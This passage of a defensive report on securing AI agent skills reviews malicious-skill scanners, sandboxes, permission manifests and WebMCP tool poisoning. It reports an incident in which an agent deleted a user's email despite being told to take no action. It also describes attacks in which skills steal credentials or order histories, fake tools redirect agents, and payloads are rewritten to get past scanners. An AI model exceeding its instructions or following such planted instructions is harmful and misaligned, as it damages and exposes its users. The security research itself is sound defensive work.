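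Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, with and without models, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. The best overall was skill-vetter, an agent skill that has a coding agent read every file and judge whether the permissions fit the stated purpose. With the Qwen3.6 model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. No registry in the study uses it. The best scanner that a registry uses, Cisco's skill-scanner, caught 95.1% with the same model but flagged 17.8% of the harmless skills.

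Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged access to passwords or keys without checking whether the skill needed it. In some of the misses, the model had detected the harmful behaviour but rated its severity too low to block the skill or dismissed it in a later review step. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these mistakes, its results improved in eight of nine test settings.

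A scanner's accuracy also depends heavily on the model it uses. On a set of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a scanner finds most malicious skills and most of its alarms are right.

A company may prefer to check skills with a small model on its own machines to avoid sending private code to an outside service. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found in public registries. When asked directly for a verdict, the models caught between 0% and 10% of the skills.

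In SkillLite, fixed programs pick out suspicious passages in a skill, and a language model works out from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do. The model then judges the passages against that purpose. With Google's Gemma 4 E4B, this approach raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 73.7%, while false alarms on 299 harmless skills rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. On two larger datasets made up mostly of constructed attacks, SkillLite's detection rates were 87% and 96%, with about 5% false alarms on each.

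### Tracing data through the whole skill

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a file-by-file scanner could easily miss. A troubleshooting skill tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a remote server. Each file looks like ordinary troubleshooting, and the theft is visible only when someone reads all three together.

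Their system, MalSkills, combines program analysis with a model's judgment:

1. Rules and a model extract sensitive operations from every file, such as reading a key, running a command or contacting a server.
2. Program analysis, with help from the model, links these operations into a graph of what data each one uses and where the data goes next.
3. Rules search the graph for known harmful chains, and the model judges whether the evidence fits together as an attack.

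In the example, the graph connects the credentials to the upload, and a person can trace the resulting verdict back to particular files. MalSkills first asks the model for facts instead of a verdict. This should reduce the influence of text that an attacker writes to reassure the model, though the researchers accept that such text could still have an effect.

In tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, MalSkills caught 92 of 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and wrongly flagged five of 100 popular harmless ones. Without the model's final judgment, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49. Without the rules in the first step, it caught only 27 but raised no false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, MalSkills caught 70 and wrongly flagged 14.

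Most of the skills MalSkills missed were ones whose harm was only implied, for example in documentation that sent the user to an outside download. Its detailed tracing works only for code in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, so it can trace much less of a browser recipe written in plain English.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching the user's real files. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) introduces SkillDetonate, which gives a skill to a working agent in a sandbox and records what the agent and its programs do. If the agent opens a file of passwords, SkillDetonate supplies a labelled stand-in and follows the label through files, programs and the model's own text.

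It reports a problem if labelled data reaches an unapproved outside address, or if a skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. The labels help distinguish theft from legitimate use. Without them, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or use the network.

In a 2026 test, SkillDetonate caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills and flagged 2% of 150 harmless ones. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguising malicious skills got them past most scanners in the same test but made little difference to SkillDetonate's results. Each skill takes about two and a half minutes to check, so 100,000 would take about 177 days on one machine or just under two days on a hundred.

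Most of the misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. This is only partly reassuring, because another agent might. Other skills did nothing because the sandbox lacked a live server, a key or an account the attack needed.

### How far the results can be compared

| Check | Malicious skills tested | Harmless skills tested | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
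| *SkillsMetric*, rules | 266, constructed | 2,000, real | 62% | About 5% |
| skill-vetter, model (Yang and colleagues) | 886, mixed | 591, mixed | 93% | 6.3% |
| SkillLite, small model (Ou and colleagues) | 157, real | 299, real | 74% | 4.8% |
| MalSkills, combined analysis | 100, real | 100, real | 92% | 5% |
| SkillDetonate, sandbox | 622, real | 150, constructed | 87% | 2% |

The five checks in this table were not all tested on the same skills, so their order could change if they were. Ou and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a model on three datasets, and it caught 71%, 26% and 7% of the malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources into a set of 9,740 skills, reports a similar problem. Detectors trained on some sources flagged too many harmless skills from others, while existing scanners kept false alarms down largely by missing malicious skills.

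The labels are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labeled malicious and confirmed only 95. They classed 34 of the others as harmless and the rest as risky or unclear. A scanner that passes one of those 34 would be wrong by Liu and colleagues' labels but right by Yang and colleagues'.

SkillDetonate's 87% also depends on which skills it was tested on. The researchers started with the 703 ClawHub skills from *MalSkillBench* and left out 81 whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. Many of the 703 are also copies of each other. Only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates.

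### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. The table applies SkillDetonate's rates to 100,000 skills, using two of the percentages of malicious skills from the section on harmful skills.

| | Liu and colleagues: 157 in 98,380 | Koi's first ClawHub count: 341 in 2,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,936 |
| Malicious skills caught (87%) | 139 | 10,384 |
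| Malicious skills missed | 21 | 1,552 |
| Harmless skills flagged (2%) | 1,997 | 1,761 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 6.5% | About 85% |

In the first case, a registry that removed every flagged skill would remove about 14 harmless skills for each malicious one. If a person instead spent ten minutes checking each flagged skill, the review would take about 356 hours, or more than two and a half hours per malicious skill found. In the second case, most flagged skills are malicious, but so are about 1 in 57 of the skills that pass, compared with about 1 in 4,700 in the first case.

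The 87% and the 2% come from different test sets. The malicious skills came from ClawHub, while the harmless ones came from a synthetic set and seem to be three versions each of only 50 skills. The 2% is also based on just three false alarms in 150. Even if the 150 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 5.7%, which would put the share of correct alarms in the first case between about 2% and 25%.

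False alarms can also be rarer in practice than on a test set. MalSkills flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its own test. At that rate, a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but it flagged only 620 skills, and the researchers judged 400 of those malicious after reading them. Perhaps the popular skills in the test do more things that look suspicious than the average skill in a registry does. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scan missed.

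A second check can reduce how many alarms people have to review. *Context Matters* (2026) examined skills that scanners had flagged, together with the repositories they came from. With that context, only 0.52% of the sample still looked suspicious, and the check cost about one cent per skill. But an attacker can also supply a convincing repository, as the person behind the Paperclip clones did by copying the real one.

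### What registries run now

ClawHub first checked skills with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, the scan initially ran after a skill was published, and ClawHub automatically approved skills rated "benign". An audit now combines two scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page still listed VirusTotal as a source of supporting evidence, but the current one doesn't.

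ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its purpose. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made the final judgment in the July version. It also includes an example of why one scanner may not be enough. A demonstration skill claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints the user's environment variables, which often include keys. In the sample output, Cisco's scanner rates the skill safe, while SkillSpector advises caution.

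ClawHub gives each skill a status, such as Pass, Review or Malicious, and a risk level that reflects how much power the skill has when used as intended. A legitimate coffee-ordering skill could get "Review" and "Medium" because it can spend money. According to the current OpenClaw page, an audit is "not a guarantee" that a skill is free of risk.

The scanners behind these audits rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills. All three flagged only 0.69% of the skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner.

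This is partly because VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in files, while SkillSpector examines instructions and permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub ultimately judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub judged merely suspicious. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, and not just stopped listing it, it has dropped the scanner that best matched its own malicious verdicts. But those verdicts came from a model, so the study can't show which scanner was right. Several of the researchers work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA.

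A single warning is weak evidence that a skill is malicious, because so many skills carry one. In a later collection of audits by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector warned against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills. Even if 11.9% of the skills were malicious, as in Koi's first count, and SkillSpector caught every one, only about 26% of its warnings would be for malicious skills.

skills.sh relies on three outside companies: Gen, Socket and Snyk. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that each skill's page shows the results, and so does the installer before it adds the skill. The registry hides skills flagged as malicious from search and from its list of popular skills. The Paperclip clones, which changed after they were listed, still stayed up in their harmful form for 22 days.

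Other registries check skills less thoroughly, and Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP or skills.rest. But of the 400 skills that the MalSkills researchers judged malicious, 262 came from ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all have some form of security check.

### An audit that got the year wrong

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *webmcp-browser-tools* (2026), an audit on skills.sh, gives a warning and a medium risk rating to a skill for adding WebMCP tools to web pages. One stated reason is that the skill contains deceptive claims, including "dates in the future (2026)", although the audit itself is dated 6 March 2026.

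The audit was almost certainly wrong to object to the year 2026, which had begun two months earlier, although a date later that year would have been in the future. A language model trained mostly on text from before 2026 probably wrote the finding without using the current date. The audit then treats the dates as a form of prompt injection because they could give the skill false authority.

The other findings are more reasonable. The skill claims to be "verified", which could mislead people if nobody has verified it. It also recommends several packages from the MCP-B project, whose name doesn't match the skill author's. The auditor also warns that the tools can reach the page's contents and the user's session, and that nothing separates a tool's results from instructions hidden in the page. This is true, but WebMCP tools are supposed to work inside the user's session, so a legitimate skill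 for the same job would probably get a similar warning.

In an October 2026 audit of a skill for updating software packages, Gen Agent Trust Hub also found outside text that was not clearly separated from instructions, but it rated that skill safe. The WebMCP warning therefore probably depended on the other findings, including the mistaken one, unless the auditor changed its standards between the two audits. A user who saw only the word "Warn" could not know this.

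### What a check can establish about a browser skill

Checking before installation works best for browser skills that need no login. A reviewer can run the Craigslist skill on the live site, confirm that it contacts only Craigslist, and compare its results with an ordinary search. These steps cover most of what the skill does, though the check could still become outdated.

The coffee skill is much harder to check because neither a scanner nor a model can be used to determine from its text which product the third button on the order page will buy next month. A scanner can search for web addresses that don't belong to the shop, scripts that read the browser's cookie files, and instructions to hide something from the user. A model can flag that a reordering skill has no reason to open the account's address book.

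A skill tested in a sandbox without a shop account would probably get no further than the login page, and it might pass because nothing happened. A reviewer could create a test account, but would need one for each shop, with past orders and a way to pay. The test might also place real orders unless the shop provides a way to simulate them.

Even with a working account, SkillDetonate's rules would probably miss a changed delivery address. They flag protected data sent to an unapproved destination, or changes to the user's machine. Here, the agent sends an ordinary order to the shop, which would have to be on the approved list for the skill to work. To catch the change, the reviewer would need a rule specific to shopping, such as one requiring the delivery address to match the user's saved address.

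Many browser skills are also plain text, which gives scanners less to inspect. On the 157 real malicious skills and their harmless counterparts, SkillLite's F1 score was 0.93 for packages with code in one language but only 0.46 for packages without code. Malware scanners have even less to inspect when a skill consists only of a SKILL.md file, as about 80% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' collection did.

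A benign verdict for a browser skill therefore mainly means that its contents fit its stated purpose. For example, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) gives a high-confidence "benign" verdict to a skill that loads ClawHub pages in a browser and collects their security results, because its code and instructions match that purpose. The same verdict for the coffee skill would be useful evidence that it was built to reorder coffee, but not that the next order will be the right coffee, sent to the right address.

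## Limiting what an installed skill can do

Suppose a user installs a skill that no scanner has flagged. The skill correctly compares the price of a coffee at three online shops, but it also tells the agent to open the account page at a shop where the user is logged in, copy the name, address and order history, and send them to an attacker. Whether the theft succeeds depends on what the agent can reach.

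Instructions alone are not enough to limit what an agent does. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes a case in which Summer Yue of Meta asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, and it deleted a large volume of email before the process was stopped. A read-only connection to the mailbox would have blocked the deletions regardless of the model's output.

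Despite its name, the skill format's `allowed-tools` field is only an optional list of tools approved in advance, and a skill can still reach anything the agent can (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026). Limits have to come from other software. The table shows six such limits applied to the coffee skill, one at a time.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Can the skill read the account page? | Can it send the contents away? |
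|---|---|---|---|
| Browser profile without logins | The browser and the shop | No, the shop asks for a login | There is nothing from the account to send |
| List of allowed sites | The browser, the agent application or a network filter | Yes, it is on an allowed site | Not straight to the attacker's site, if the list holds |
| No network access for scripts | The operating system or a container | Yes | Not with a script, but the browser still can |
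| Passwords and keys kept from the skill | The browser or a credential store | Yes, the user is already logged in | Yes |
| Fixed actions instead of code | The program that supplies the tools | Only if an action allows it | Only if an action allows it |
| Confirmation of payments and account changes | The agent application or the shop | Yes | Yes, because nothing is bought or changed |

### A browser profile without logins

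Most price comparisons don't need an account, so the agent can use a browser that isn't logged in to anything, such as one in Playwright's isolated mode.

An empty profile protects accounts but not the rest of the machine. If the agent can use the command line, the skill could have it read files elsewhere, including cookies from the user's everyday browser. Playwright's *Networking and Security* also warns that web content can escape the browser and run code on the user's machine, and it advises against using Playwright to browse untrusted content. Few users could follow that advice, because even a coffee shop's page may contain reviews written by strangers. Running the browser in a virtual machine or a container, which gives a program its own files and network settings, would reduce the damage.

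The coffee skill loses little in an empty profile, perhaps member discounts and delivery costs for the saved address. A reordering skill would be useless without the shop login. Playwright's *Configuration* describes an option to start an isolated session from a saved state, so the user could prepare a state that contains only that login. A harmful skill could then misuse the shop account but not the user's email.

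### Allowed sites

Chrome for Developers recommends restricting an agent to the web origins relevant to its task. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port, so a shop's search page and account page usually share one. The restriction would stop the agent from opening an attacker's site, but blocking the account page would require a rule for specific addresses on the shop's site.

Playwright MCP has lists of allowed and blocked origins, and allows every origin by default. Playwright says that the lists are "not a security boundary", because they don't affect redirects and someone can deliberately work around them. For example, a link on an allowed site might redirect the browser to a site that isn't on the list. The lists are still useful for catching an agent that strays by mistake, but Playwright tells users to rely on permissions in the application that runs the agent for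 isolation. *Networking and Security* describes the same lists without the warning about redirects, so a user who reads only that page could easily overestimate the protection they give.

A filtering proxy would be stricter. Playwright can send the browser's traffic through one, and the proxy can also check redirects to other sites because each produces a new request. However, the proxy can normally read only the domain of an encrypted request, so it couldn't distinguish the account page from the price page without decrypting the traffic, which would create another place where someone could read it.

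Even if the list is perfectly enforced, a skill could still leak data through the allowed sites. For example, it could have the agent post the order history as a product review, where the attacker could read it. The list is also inconvenient for open-ended searches, because a search for the cheapest coffee anywhere would need a new approval for every shop. Some pages would also break because they load images or payment forms from other domains.

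### Outgoing traffic from scripts

Browser settings don't cover scripts that run outside the browser. If the coffee skill includes a script, the agent could save the account page to a file and the script could upload it.

The operating system or a container can restrict what a skill's script can do. OWASP's guidance includes sample code that runs the script in a container with no network access and stops it after 30 seconds. A script that converts prices to a common unit still works there because the browser has already fetched the prices, but a script that fetches them itself would fail.

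A complete ban on network access would be impractical for many tools. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions. In *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse*, OWASP prefers a list of permitted domains to a yes-or-no setting. A "yes" would let the coffee skill contact the attacker as easily as the shops.

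Blocking the script's network access doesn't stop the agent's browser from sending data out. The agent could open an address on the attacker's site with the order history written into it, and the attacker would find the data in the site's log. The network filter therefore has to cover both the browser and any scripts.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A skill can misuse an account without learning the password. *Beyond Maliciousness* describes an agent in this position as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else. Hiding the password still helps, because a stolen password would let the attacker return after the user deletes the skill.

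Playwright MCP can keep passwords and other secrets in a separate file. The model types a placeholder, and Playwright enters the real value on the page. If the value appears as plain text in a tool's response, Playwright removes it before the model sees the response. The documentation again describes this as a convenience rather than a security boundary. It doesn't mention tying a secret to one site, so a harmful skill might be able to get the agent to type the placeholder into the wrong form.

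OWASP recommends giving each skill its own limited credentials. One of its examples is a weather skill that reads a file containing all of the agent's keys. With separate credentials, a leak would expose one key, which the user could cancel without disturbing other skills. This takes extra setup, and some services don't allow it. An online shop typically has one password for everything, so the user can't create a login that shows orders but can't place them.

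Permissions granted for one purpose can also remain available for another. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), some MCP servers never check whether a request is authorised. Many others check once and save the result for that server and resource. If a user approves email access for a newsletter skill, the coffee skill might be able to use it the next day.

### Fixed actions instead of code

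The coffee skill would be nearly harmless if the agent could only call a tool that takes a product name and one of three shops, and returns a price. The program behind the tool would set the web address and discard everything on the page except the price. The agent couldn't open the account page or contact the attacker, even if it trusted the skill completely.

This only works if the action is narrow. "Open a web page" is too broad because it accepts any address, including one with stolen data in it. The action also has to come from a trusted author, unlike MoltBrowser's community tools, and the agent must have no general browsing tools.

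Users often can't easily remove those general tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that most applications have no simple way to restrict an agent to a safe subset of a server's tools. GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools. Almost all applications also enable new tools automatically when a server adds them, so a user who approved a harmless set could later have an agent that can delete code repositories.

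*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) provides some evidence that simple restrictions help. Two existing features made attacks less successful without inspecting any text. Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, rejects any tool with the same name as an existing one, while another library, AG2, limits which calls the executing program will carry out. Scanning tool descriptions, by comparison, rejected fewer than half of the attack scenarios.

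Fixed actions are the least convenient option. Someone has to write a tool for each job and repair it when a shop changes its site, which is the work shared skills were supposed to save.

### Asking the user

An agent can also stop and ask for approval before it does something important. In the hotel demonstration Cloudflare describes, the booking tool waits until a person presses "Confirm Reservation" on the page. If the browser runs on Cloudflare's machines, the user first has to find the session and open a live view of it, so the agent can't complete a booking unattended.

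The confirmation is most useful when it comes from the shop, because the checkout page shows the item, price and delivery address that the shop will use. The agent's summary is less reliable, because the skill may contain instructions to leave out a changed address.

A rule that covers only payments and account changes wouldn't apply to the coffee skill, which just needs to read one page and open another. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns website developers that even a read-only tool, such as one that returns a user's favourite products, can reveal private information. An application could ask the user before opening any account page, but each prompt makes the agent less useful. If a prompt takes 30 seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about $0.17, more than the $0.10 the Craigslist skill saves per search. People who see many prompts may also start approving them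 without reading them.

A second model could answer some of these questions instead. Chrome for Developers suggests a "critic" that compares each planned action with the user's request, usually without access to the web page or other untrusted text. It would probably flag that comparing coffee prices doesn't require an order history. But it could make mistakes, so Google classes it as a probabilistic protection, unlike a site restriction or a confirmation step.

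### How many attacks a permission system stops

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of permissions for general agent skills. Its system gives each skill a manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do, such as reading files or posting data to the web. Before every tool call, the system works out which permissions the action needs and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Before the agent runs a script, a small helper agent reads it to see what it would do.

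For example, if an attacker adds a "backup" script like the one described earlier to a document skill, SkillGuard detects that the script would post data to the web, which the manifest doesn't include, and blocks it. This check doesn't depend on whether the backup is legitimate, which agents struggled to judge in Schmotz and colleagues' experiments.

Pan and colleagues ran 50 skills from those experiments on three coding agents, with one plausible and one obvious attack for each skill. The attack rates below combine both kinds, and the task rates come from the runs with plausible attacks.

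| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard | Average time per run, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67%, 45% | 92.9%, 92.9% | 258 s, 343 s |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36%, 10% | 97.6%, 78.0% | 190 s, 365 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5%, 3% | 70.7%, 70.7% | 338 s, 193 s |

Across all three agents, SkillGuard lowered the success rate of plausible attacks from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%. The reduction was largest on Codex, but SkillGuard also broke about one in five of the tasks that Codex could otherwise complete. Claude Code got faster with SkillGuard, mainly because it tended to give up when SkillGuard blocked an action, whereas the other two agents looked for another way to complete the task.

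SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. If a browser skill had the same overhead and tokens made up its whole cost, a $0.12 Craigslist search would cost about $0.15, and the saving from using the skill would fall from $0.10 to $0.07.

Pan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the protection, because the test automatically approved every permission request that a manifest covered, while a real user might refuse some. But the test also favored SkillGuard, because the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills, before anyone added an attack. This is a fair test of a trusted skill that someone later tampers with, as long as the old manifest stays in force. But an attacker who publishes a new skill can also write its manifest, and could list permission to post data to the web.

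Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill already had. An email skill needs permission to send email, so SkillGuard couldn't distinguish sending a message the user wanted from forwarding the whole inbox. The coffee skill would have a similar problem, because fetching prices and the account page both require permission to read web pages. Pan and colleagues suggest adding limits on domains and addresses.

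*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposes a sandbox with a stricter guarantee that a skill can't reach anything outside its declared permissions, even if it tries to give itself more. This would make permissions harder to evade, but a harmful skill could still misuse the ones it has.

### What OWASP asks for

The June 2026 version of OWASP's guidance rates both excessive permissions and weak isolation as high risks. It asks platforms to:

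- reject any skill without a permission manifest
- enforce the manifest while the skill runs, and compare it with what the skill does in a test
- limit network access to named domains
- run skills in containers by default, with each skill in a separate process

This would be a large change for some agents. OpenClaw can run its tools in a container, but OWASP says users have to set this up themselves and most never do.

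OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a common manifest that different agents could read. For the coffee skill, the manifest could list the three shops, deny all other network access and turn off the command line. An agent that enforced the manifest would block the direct upload to the attacker. It would still allow access to the account page, because the format's example lists domains rather than individual pages.

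OWASP's sample "secure" backup skill for OpenClaw doesn't follow OWASP's own advice. It is allowed to read any file and connect to any site, which is all the access a skill needs to steal the user's documents. OWASP's mitigations for the two risks also omit separate browser profiles and payment confirmation, which matter more for browser skills than for most others.

The proposed format does protect against lasting changes by forbidding skills, by default, from altering the files that store an agent's identity, memory and standing instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that software can already watch such files for unauthorised changes. This takes little effort and shouldn't interfere with legitimate skills, because none of them needs to rewrite the agent's core memory without the user knowing. It would help against attacks that continue after the user deletes the skill.

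### Choosing a combination

For the coffee skill, an empty browser profile and a network filter would stop the theft, provided the agent also can't read the user's private files. Neither requires the user to approve each step. If the filter failed, the attacker would learn little more than which coffee the user was looking for.

A reordering skill needs more protection and still carries more risk. The user could give it a browser profile with only the coffee shop's login, restrict its network access to the shop and its payment provider, and confirm each order on the checkout page. A harmful skill could still read the order history and perhaps post it on the shop's site, but it couldn't easily reach the user's email or place a large order unnoticed.

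These limits reduce the possible loss even when no one knows whether the skill is malicious. In the earlier calculation for a $0.10 saving, cutting the possible loss from $500 to $5 would raise the acceptable chance of a compromise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

### Tools published by the website

The user could also use tools that the shops publish through WebMCP instead of the outside skill, so no third party has to write instructions for the site. A shop's search tool performs a fixed action, and the shop already controls the prices and the account page.

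The user still has to trust the shop's own text. A shop that knows agents are comparing prices could describe its search tool as returning "the best price available". The tool's results may also contain reviews or other material from strangers. A single shop's tools can't compare three shops fairly, so the agent or another skill still has to do that.

Third-party scripts are a more serious problem. Many sites load advertising or analytics code from other companies, and these scripts can also register WebMCP tools on the page. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a malicious script could do during four tasks, including an online checkout. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool, which then sent task data to the attacker.

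| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a real tool with a fake one of the same name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Registered the fake tool before the real one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Buried that instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

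Replacing a tool worked almost every time because the agent couldn't tell the fake from the real one, and a stronger model wouldn't help much with that. But these attacks usually stopped the task, so the user would probably notice something was wrong. Adding an extra tool worked less often, but the task usually finished normally.

The experiment assumes that the attacker already controls a script on the shop's page. Such a script could often read the page's contents without an agent, and it would be there even if the user had chosen an outside skill. WebMCP adds to the risk mainly by letting the script request information from the agent. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides for the group that drafts the standard, assumes that agents may have the user's payment details and context from several websites. A fake checkout tool could request these even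 if the shop's page never displayed them.

Lee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to the origin that supplied it, limiting what data third-party tools receive, and logging every registration and call. An agent that could see that an advertising company had registered the checkout tool could refuse to use it. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a prototype that checks tool ownership and monitors what tools do. Because the prototype runs as JavaScript in the page, it can detect and contain hidden behaviour during a tool call but can't prevent it, which would require isolation in the browser itself. The paper also reports that checking tool descriptions for malicious text was weak protection. An attacker who could revise the attack got past that check with 15 of 16 payloads, usually after one rewrite, by moving the deception into the tool's name.

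When a shop offers website tools, they are still the better choice, used with the same limits on logins, network access and payments. But WebMCP is still in a Chrome trial and most websites haven't published a tool, according to Search Engine Journal. Shopify's storefronts are a large exception, but someone comparing three shops may well find that at least one has no tools for the agent to call.
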